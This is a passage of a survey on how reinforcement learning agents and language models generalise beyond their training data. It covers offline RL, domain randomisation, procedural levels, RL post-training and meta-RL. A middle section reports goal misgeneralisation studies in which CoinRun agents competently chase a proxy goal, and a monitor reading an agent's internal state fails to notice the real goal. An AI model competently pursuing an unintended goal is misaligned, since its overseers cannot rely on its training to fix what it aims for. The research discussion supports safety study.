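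where r is the recorded reward and s′ the recorded next state. The action π(s′) is what the current policy would do there, and the data may not contain it. If choosing that action inflates the estimate by b at every step, the inflation in a long chain of states approaches γb/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.1, this is 9.9. An agent that acted while it learned would try the overrated action, get a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. An offline agent never gets that correction.

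The simplest remedy is to charge the policy for departing from the data. In the version that Gao and colleagues use as their starting point, training adjusts the policy to maximise

Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²,

which is the estimated value minus the squared distance from the recorded action a. An untried action with an estimate of 2.0 at a distance of 1.2 then scores 2.0 − 1.44 = 0.56, and the recorded action wins with 1.0. The penalty would reject a truly better action at the same distance just as firmly. Other methods work on the estimates themselves. Some lower the values of unfamiliar actions, as Yao and colleagues do beyond the neighbourhood of the data's convex hull. Others add normalisation layers to the value network, which Gao and colleagues credit with preventing overestimation.

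Gao and colleagues' own method adds artificial data by mixing a recorded step with a neighbouring one, either the step just before or after it or the most similar one anywhere in the dataset. They prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with the distance between the two steps, so they mix only neighbours. Added to existing offline algorithms, the method set new best results on small datasets and made the policies more robust to noise.

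These methods help an agent make better use of the region its data cover. The new points lie between recorded states, so the method interpolates in state space, and the penalty discourages extrapolation without making it more accurate. Neither helps much if the environment changes after training. If gravity changes, for example, the recorded actions may be wrong.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

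The agents described so far fail by losing competence. The robot falls over, or the arm misses the cup. An agent can also remain competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random positions, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

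In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a policy that just keeps moving right and sometimes jumps. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

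"Go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the training data fit both goals equally well. The same problem arose with the sine and the polynomial in Aguilar and colleagues' experiments. The network's inductive bias determines which goal the agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the network's value estimates were highest just before the wall. Whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to those estimates, so the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the goal.

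A little variety in training can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. One reader, commenting on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated from the plot that failures fell to about a third. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level later found coins everywhere.

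Agents don't always learn the intended goal when 2% of training levels distinguish it from a substitute. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three small maze games, varying this share. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 1% in one game and about 10% in the other two. If returns range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 in average return, and training may stop before it eliminates so small a loss. Methods that searched for levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return needed fewer distinguishing levels.

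Agents' wrong goals can also be fairly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations and fitted a preference score to each object. For 90% of the pairs left out of the fit, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Shape mattered more than colour in these experiments. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time, so which feature matters more may depend on the experiment.

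Langosco and colleagues formally distinguish the two kinds of failure by asking whether a path is better explained by a policy aiming at some goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to nearby squares. In a grid, the probability of the goal explanation was 0.9999 for paths that headed for the wrong place and 0.07 for paths that imitated a loss of competence. They generated these paths from hand-written rules, so the result checks the definition only on clear cases. The definition also requires the agent's reward to be low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it does not specify how low.

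### What each failure means for safety

An agent that loses competence outside its training range can cause serious accidents. A car that misjudges an icy bend, for example, can kill people. But the behaviour usually looks wrong, and the remedies are familiar. Engineers can limit where the system operates, watch for unfamiliar inputs and switch to a simpler controller. These measures have to take effect early, because after a few bad steps the system may be unable to recover.

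Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The only harm in CoinRun is a missed coin, so the experiment is evidence that a capable agent can pursue the wrong goal, but not of how much harm this would cause in advanced systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the experiment only to illustrate how a model can draw the wrong general lesson from its training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that many training strategies risk teaching an agent the wrong goal when two goals produce the same behaviour in training.

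Wrong goals are also harder to catch. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. That state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so a monitor reading it could detect little when the coin moved. Armstrong and colleagues had more success by asking a person about the goal itself. Their company's proprietary method produced two candidate goals from unlabelled test levels, and a person chose between them using example images. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

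Making an agent competent in more conditions reduces the risk that it fails through lack of skill, but may increase the danger from a wrong goal, because the agent can pursue that goal more skillfully. A high success rate doesn't show that the agent learned the intended goal if every test situation equally rewards the other goals it might have learned instead. Safety tests therefore need some situations in which these goals call for different actions.

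### Whether the tests were simply harder

A low score outside the training range could mean that the task became harder, or even impossible. This objection applies to Packer and colleagues' benchmark because they chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one. A heavy robot with weak motors, for example, may be unable to hop 20 metres under any policy.

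Easy test settings can also hide a failure to extrapolate. In MountainCar, PPO scored higher on extrapolation than on interpolation because many extreme settings combined a light car with a strong push, which made the hill easy to climb. Kirk and colleagues note that equal training and test scores don't imply perfect generalisation if the test set is easier.

The most direct way to measure how much of a performance drop is due to extrapolation is to train another agent under the test conditions. Suppose an agent's success falls from 90% to 40% when gravity doubles. If an agent trained at double gravity reaches only 45%, at most a small part of the drop is clearly due to extrapolation. If it reaches 85%, nearly all of the drop is. Packer and colleagues did train and test agents on the extreme versions, but their tables omit those scores, so readers can't use this comparison to tell how much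 of Hopper's fall to 10% is due to extrapolation.

Some later studies include this control. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test levels are unsolvable and use agents trained only on test-type levels to show what return is realistic. The oracle in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* has the same purpose, but in two environments another agent slightly outperformed it at double mass and damping, probably because the robot that gathered the oracle's data had struggled under those conditions and left much of the state space unexplored.

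Testing agents on an easier version of a task avoids the need for a ceiling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained on Atari games on simplified versions of those games. The agents' performance dropped sharply across several algorithms and architectures, while people's did not. Added difficulty can't explain that drop, and it can't easily explain the CoinRun result either, since moving the coin away from the far end usually shortens the route to it.

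Robot benchmarks increasingly hold the task constant. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies 22 kinds of disturbance without changing the goal or the test for success, and compares each result with a matching undisturbed run. This rules out a changed goal, but a disturbance such as a noisy sensor can still make the task harder for any policy. Comparing policies under the same disturbances helps show how much of the loss is avoidable. Two of the models tested succeeded 95% of the time without disturbances but differed by 7.7 percentage points with them, so at least that much of the weaker model's loss was avoidable. By the same reasoning, the 23-point difference between *RoboSeed* and *E0.5* on displaced arms can't be due to impossible tasks.

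## The view that broad enough training makes extrapolation unnecessary

Some robot policies cope with a displaced arm much better than others, so many of the failures are avoidable. The obvious remedy is to displace the arm during training too. Some researchers propose broader training as a general answer to the problem of extrapolation. They argue that if training covers enough situations, nearly everything an agent meets in use will be close to something it has practised, so how networks behave far from their data will rarely matter.

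Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, describe this strategy as collecting enough data to turn a problem into interpolation, and credit it with the successes of speech recognition and computer vision. A practical advantage over designing better architectures is that the engineer only needs to know what might vary, not which operation, such as taking a minimum, to build into the network.

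Staying close to the data also makes errors more predictable. Kutz and colleagues trained the same network 1,000 times, from different random starting weights, on a noisy curve between x = 20 and x = 40. All the runs fitted the training data about equally well, but on the wider range from 0 to 50 their errors ranged from about 29 to 185 and averaged 67. Tests inside the training range therefore can't distinguish the good runs from the bad ones.

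### Randomising a simulator

Real robots learn slowly and can damage themselves, so engineers often train policies in simulation. A policy that relies on the simulator's exact friction or lighting may fail on the real robot. Domain randomisation addresses this by varying the simulator's settings during training.

According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually begin by calibrating the simulator against the real robot, so that random variation around it will cover real conditions. They then choose a range for each setting. Each training episode uses a new random draw from these ranges, and training searches for the policy π with the highest average return,

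J(π) = E_c [ E(G | π, c) ],

where the context c is one complete set of simulator settings and G is the return. The policy then runs on the real robot with no further training. The hope is that reality lies between the simulated contexts, as measured by environment parameters.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the method to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They randomised the lights, the camera's position and angle, and the number of distracting objects, and gave every surface random colours, gradients or checks. The simulated scenes looked nothing like a real room, but they argued that with enough variation, the real world might look to the network like one more variation. On 480 real photographs, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

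*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) measures the effect of randomisation by comparing two networks that estimate the cube's orientation from camera images. The network trained without randomisation had an average error of 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomisation, the error was 7° in simulation and 8° on real images. The randomised network did slightly worse in simulation because it could no longer exploit details that only the simulator had.

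### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult when there are dozens of settings. If the ranges are too narrow, they miss reality, and if they are too wide, the agent may fail so often at the start that it learns nothing. The Rubik's cube team therefore developed automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. Every setting starts at its calibrated value, and a program then repeats three steps:

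1. It picks one setting at random, such as friction, and fixes it at the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws the other settings from within their ranges.
2. It runs the policy in this environment and records the result.
3. When it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed amount. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves that end inwards.

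Between these checks, the policy trains on environments drawn from across the current ranges. This creates a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets harder as the policy improves.

The team measured how broad the training was by averaging the logarithms of the ranges' widths. They tested policies on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to up to 50 target orientations in a row. The table converts their measure into widths relative to those of the policy trained on the narrowest ranges.

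| Policy | Average width of ranges | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, small | 1 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 3.3 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 |
| Ranges chosen by hand | At most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 |

The broadest policies also trained for longest, so their results can't be attributed to breadth alone. The fairest comparison is between the "large" policy and the one with hand-chosen ranges, which trained for about the same time. They did about equally well in simulation, but the broader "large" policy had five times as many successes on the real hand. Each real-world figure is an average of only ten trials.

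The most broadly trained policy completed all the moves of a full Rubik's cube scramble in 20% of trials and half of the moves in 60%, using a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, it never completed a full scramble.

A real hand also has properties that the simulator has no setting for, so it can lie outside the simulated contexts however widely the settings vary. The team tried to allow for this by adding disturbances generated by networks with random weights. They also gave the policy a memory, and suspected that the policy worked partly by adjusting to each environment during use.

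### How performance rose with the number of levels

A program can widen the range of friction values, but a level's layout has no such range, so designers use procedural generation, in which a program builds a new level from each random seed. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) created CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, for the same number of steps, and tested them on new levels from the same generator.

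| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

A smaller network reached only 87.6% with 16,000 levels and 90.0% with unlimited levels, so an agent also needs enough capacity to benefit from more varied training. The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, success on new mazes was 68% after training on 1,000 mazes and reached 99% only with 128,000.

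In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to the 16 Procgen games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, adding levels eventually raised the training score too, which is unusual in machine learning. They suggest that easy levels prepare the agent for harder ones.

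They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with each completed level leading to the next. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use. Long training on the same situations therefore does not make up for a lack of variety.

All these tests use levels from the same generator as the training levels, so they give no evidence about features the generator never changes. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, for example, still ignored a moved coin after training on 100,000 levels.

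### Choosing what to practise

Random levels waste time if most are too easy or too hard. Prioritized Level Replay is a method that returns to levels where the agent still has something to learn. It estimates this from the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which compares the agent's value estimate for a state, V(s), with the reward r it then received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the agent valued a state at 2, received a reward of 1 and reached a state with a discounted value of 3, then δ = 2 and the first estimate was too low. Large errors suggest that the agent doesn't yet understand the level. The method also revisits levels that it hasn't used for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

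In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) applied this idea inside a world model, a network that predicts the next image and reward from past images and actions. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded agents of mixed ability playing a million steps across 200 levels, and trained a world model on the recordings. A new agent then practised entirely inside the world model. Half of its runs started from random recorded states, and the rest started from states where earlier runs had gone much better than the agent predicted.

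The table gives average returns on new levels.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random practice | World model, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

With random practice, the world model gave almost no advantage over the best method that learned directly from the recordings. Nearly all the improvement came from choosing what to practise. The approach could be valuable where nobody can write a simulator. But the world model is also a function approximator, so its predictions are least reliable in situations outside its training distribution, where extra practice would help most.

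### The problem of combinations

The main objection to broad training is that situations multiply faster than anyone can cover them. Suppose a household robot's environment varies in ten ways, such as lighting, floor friction and the weight of the load, and each factor has five possible values. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

A robot that practised each combination for a minute would need almost 19 years, which is feasible with many simulators running in parallel. With twenty factors, there are about 95 trillion combinations, and practising each for a minute would take 180 million years.

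Training on 10,000 random combinations of the ten factors covers about 0.1% of them, and a new combination usually differs from the nearest training example in two or three factors. If the policy has to learn every combination separately, 0.1% coverage is far too little.

Defenders of broad training reply that a network may learn the factors separately. In the simplest case, each factor makes its own contribution to the correct output y, whatever the others are doing:

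y = b + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + f₁₀(c₁₀).

This function has only 41 unknown numbers: one baseline, plus four differences from it for each of the ten factors. In principle, 41 well-chosen, noise-free examples determine the output for all 9,765,625 combinations. If pairs of factors also interact, the count rises to 761. The learner needs every combination only if all ten factors interact in every possible way.

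Random training also quickly covers the combinations of values within small groups of factors. There are 1,125 ways to pair a value of one factor with a value of another, and 200 random environments will probably include all or nearly all of them. How much data a learner needs therefore depends more on how strongly the factors interact, and on whether the network finds the simple structure when it exists, than on the size of the full grid.

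*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that when a network represents visual features as separate contributions that add up, two combinations per feature value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the others. Networks also generalised better to new combinations when each feature had more possible values. Networks sometimes learn this kind of additive representation, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

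In control problems, the factors often interact. A walking robot may need only a small correction for a heavy load or a slippery floor alone, but a different gait for both together. Designers can't always predict which combinations will cause trouble, which is one argument for methods that search for an agent's weak points.

### Where simulation runs out

Broad training is easiest when a computer can generate varied experience. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk with reinforcement learning in simulation. Figure collected years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours, and the policy then worked on a real robot without changes.

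Using a hammer is much harder to learn this way because the result depends on small forces and frictions between the hammer and the hand, so a technique that works in a slightly inaccurate simulator may fail in reality. Handling ropes, balloons and half-full wine glasses is harder still. Companies must pay people to demonstrate such tasks or let an unfinished robot learn by trial and error, so Lee doubts that general-purpose robots will be widely used commercially within a few years.

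Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is more optimistic. He expects robotics to follow language models, first imitating huge amounts of recorded behaviour and then using reinforcement learning in simulation. As early evidence, he cites GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots on basic tasks without further training. Its training included first-person video of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots. But he describes the field as rich in science and poor in data, since robotics has no equivalent of the internet's text. He thinks the best solution is to build simulations from recordings of the real world, train in them and then return to the real robot.

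Lee and Vedder agree that data are the bottleneck but disagree about whether simulators will soon be good enough to remove it. Success at walking is weak evidence about tasks that involve handling objects.

### What reinforcement learning can reinforce

Large language models are the hardest case for both sides. People who hold the coverage view can attribute nearly any success to the breadth of the training text, while people who think networks generalise only locally have to explain how these models can solve problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. Outsiders rarely know what the training text contained, so the clearest evidence comes from controlled experiments on smaller models.

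These experiments study models that first learn to predict text and then train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A common method then computes each solution's advantage,

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.

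If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will produce a correct solution in fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight. This kind of training therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

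*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning abilities. It counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, so a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

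The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the training made models more reliable without giving them new abilities, and may even have narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

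### When training adds an ability

Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on how hard the training problems are. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They first trained the models on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on easier or harder problems.

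On problems within the original range, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first attempt but not within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the second stage used problems with 11 to 14 operations, success within 128 attempts also rose, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations that the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were much too hard didn't produce this gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities at the edge of what a model can do. Measured by the number of operations, this is extrapolation over a short distance.

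They also tested whether a model could apply its skills in a new setting, for example by going from problems about zoos to problems about schools. This failed when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the first stage's training data. When it made up 1%, with only the simplest problems included, reinforcement learning produced good results even on problems with 20 operations.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked at which methods a model used before and after reinforcement learning. Their problems used a number system with 11 elements and scrambled symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A solver could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result. One version of the model learned from examples that worked forwards, one from examples that worked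 backwards, and one from a random mix of the two. All three solved about 80% of problems with 2 to 5 steps.

The models then trained on problems with 6 to 9 steps. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forwards-only model and 50% for the backwards-only one. The mixed model reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a new method appear. The variety of examples in the first stage limited how much each model could improve in the second.

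Some results point the other way. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that explored artificial programming problems for a long time, then suddenly learned procedures that their starting models lacked. Cai and colleagues raised success within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But they gave each model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 difficult problems per round. Their result shows that a few examples can help reinforcement learning succeed on new problems, but not that it can find the missing ideas alone.

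### Learning to combine skills

If networks learned every skill separately and combined them freely, training on single skills would be enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data structures such as lists and search trees. One set of models was trained on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, and another on sequences of operations, where each step starts from the result of the previous one.

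The models trained on single operations improved at those but gained little or nothing on sequences. The models trained on sequences improved at sequences and did about as well on single operations. Sequence training also helped on problems up to three times as large as any in training, though accuracy fell as size increased. It brought only modest gains on tasks that needed a new skill, such as turning a story about appointments into a search tree.

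He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound. If a model errs with probability ε on the single operations it practised, its chance of failing a sequence of T operations is at most

C · ε,

where the coverage factor C compares how often each situation arises during sequences with how often it arose in training. C can't be smaller than T as long as the model has some chance of getting through the whole sequence. With ε = 0.1%, T = 20 and training that matches the sequences perfectly, the limit is 2%. If some situation is ten times rarer in training than in the sequences, C is at least 200 and the limit rises to 20% or more. If the situation never came up in training, there is no guarantee at all. This is close to Ross and colleagues' analysis of imitation learning, with intermediate results in place of a robot's states.

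Other studies also find that practice at combining skills carries over to new combinations. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model solved 4.8% of problems that chained four functions in new ways. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount of training on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

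*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produces combined skills only in models that have already learned the separate skills. Even then, some combinations are harder than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. Models generalised to more numbers and to expressions with new structures, but remained weak on expressions with most of their nesting on the right, such as a × (b − (c + d)).

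The mathematics benchmark in *OMEGA* (2025) gives the least encouraging results. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on single skills above 69%, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to problems that needed two skills at once. Accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

Based on these studies, reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills as well as make them more reliable, and these combinations extend somewhat beyond the training range. The evidence that it creates new basic skills or strategies is much weaker. All of these models are small compared with the best current ones, so the results are better evidence of how the training works than of its limits.

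### New theorems and everyday work

The best models have since done things that would have been hard to predict from these experiments. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Claude model found the central algorithm in Anthropic's separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), with no human input. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

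Nobody had proved these theorems before, so the models can't have copied the proofs from their training data. But how far the problems lay from that data depends on whether we compare whole proofs or individual steps. A proof can be longer than any in the training data and reach a conclusion unlike any of theirs while each step resembles a familiar one. It would then be extrapolation when judged as a whole, but a long chain of interpolations when judged step by step. To decide between these descriptions, someone would have to compare the steps with the training data, including whatever problems the companies generated for reinforcement learning.

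Researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days. This is only weak evidence that the key idea was close to known mathematics, because simplifying a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

Search and checkable answers also make it possible to succeed with a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model suggests a good next step 30% of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right in one go is

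0.3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 30 billion. If a checker could recognise each good step, the model would need only about 67 suggestions on average. Real checkers are less helpful than this, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the goal. Still, the example shows how a modest ability far from the training data can become a reliable one. The same checkers provide rewards for training, so companies can generate practice problems in mathematics and programming almost without limit. Lee thinks this is why progress in those fields has been so much faster than in most office work, which involves people and events that nobody can simulate well.

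Results from the research group Epoch AI fit that explanation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

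Epoch AI's tasks are surely closer to ordinary writing than a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is, so distance from the training text can't easily explain why the models did worse on them. The lack of an automatic check is a better explanation, since it makes both practice and search harder. This is a problem for the simplest version of the coverage view, which holds that only breadth of experience matters. A defender can reply that reinforcement learning on checkable problems is itself a form of coverage, and that training has so far barely covered the skill of judging which findings matter.

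## The view that agents must adapt after deployment

The team that trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube suspected that the hand's policy worked partly by adjusting to each environment during use. Some researchers think that agents in general need this ability. Training always leaves some doubt about what a new environment is like, and an agent can often resolve that doubt by acting and watching what happens.

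### Why limited training hides part of the problem

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a map that identifies the right enclosure, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better strategy, although it wasn't the best in any training zoo.

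The problem is fully observed, because the map contains all the information the robot needs. But the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read a new one, and this has the same effect as hiding part of the state. Suppose D is the agent's training experience and P(M | D) is the probability, given that experience, that its environment is M. The return to expect from a policy π in use is then

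J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π),

where the sum runs over the possible environments and J_M(π) is the policy's return in environment M. Maximising J means solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see part of the state. Here the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, because the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. The best policy for a POMDP usually depends on what has happened so far, since past observations and rewards are evidence about the hidden part.

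They illustrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode, while a wrong one earns −1 and the agent guesses again, up to 20 times. Suppose the agent gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Policy | Success within three guesses | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the likeliest label | 50% | −10 |
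| Guess at random, favouring likelier labels | 73% | −1.9 |
| Eliminate wrong labels, likeliest first | 100% | −0.7 |

Repeating the best guess fails half the time, and each failure brings a penalty of 20. Elimination brings no penalty half the time, a penalty of 1 with probability 0.3, and a penalty of 2 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.7. The random policy chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the agent's belief in it, which is the best an agent without memory can do.

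Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm to label 10,000 images, and it learned to repeat its first guess. A version that ruled out its wrong guesses did equally well on the training images and better on new ones. The new images came from the same distribution as the training images, so an agent can need to adapt even when the distribution hasn't changed.

A policy can also be a bad choice even if it is the best one in nearly every possible environment. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of environments and costs 200 per step in the rest. Over 100 steps, an agent that always takes the action can expect −101, and one that never takes it gets 0. An agent that tries it once and stops if it is penalised can expect

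0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 97.

The argument proves that the best policy adapts if the probabilities P(M | D) are right, but it doesn't show how a network could obtain them. The method that Ghosh and colleagues tested on Procgen has no memory. It trains four policies on different samples of the levels and combines them, so the agent acts more randomly where they disagree. It beat PPO on three of four games and matched it on the other. This is evidence that ignoring uncertainty hurts performance, but not that adapting during an episode helps.

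### RL² and learning in memory

In *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot cook that works in a different kitchen for each customer. Learning each kitchen from scratch would take too long and could be dangerous, because an untrained robot acts almost at random. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) instead trains the robot in many kitchens so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one. This takes much more training data, and the robot may learn to adapt only to kitchens like those it trained in.

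RL², which did poorly in Packer and colleagues' benchmark, is one of the best-known methods. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, use a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Training repeats three steps:

1. A program picks a random environment and clears the network's memory.
2. The agent plays n episodes there. At each step, the network receives the state, its last action, the reward and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. It keeps its memory from one episode to the next.
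3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all n episodes.

The objective is therefore to maximise

E_M [G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ],

where Gᵢ is the agent's return in episode i, with later rewards discounted. An agent can do well by this measure if it spends the first episode exploring and uses what it finds in the others. In a maze whose target stays in place, for example, it should search efficiently once and then go straight to the target. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, nobody has to program this exploration, because the objective already rewards it.

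After deployment, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. The network still needs to receive rewards, because they are its main evidence about which environment it is in.

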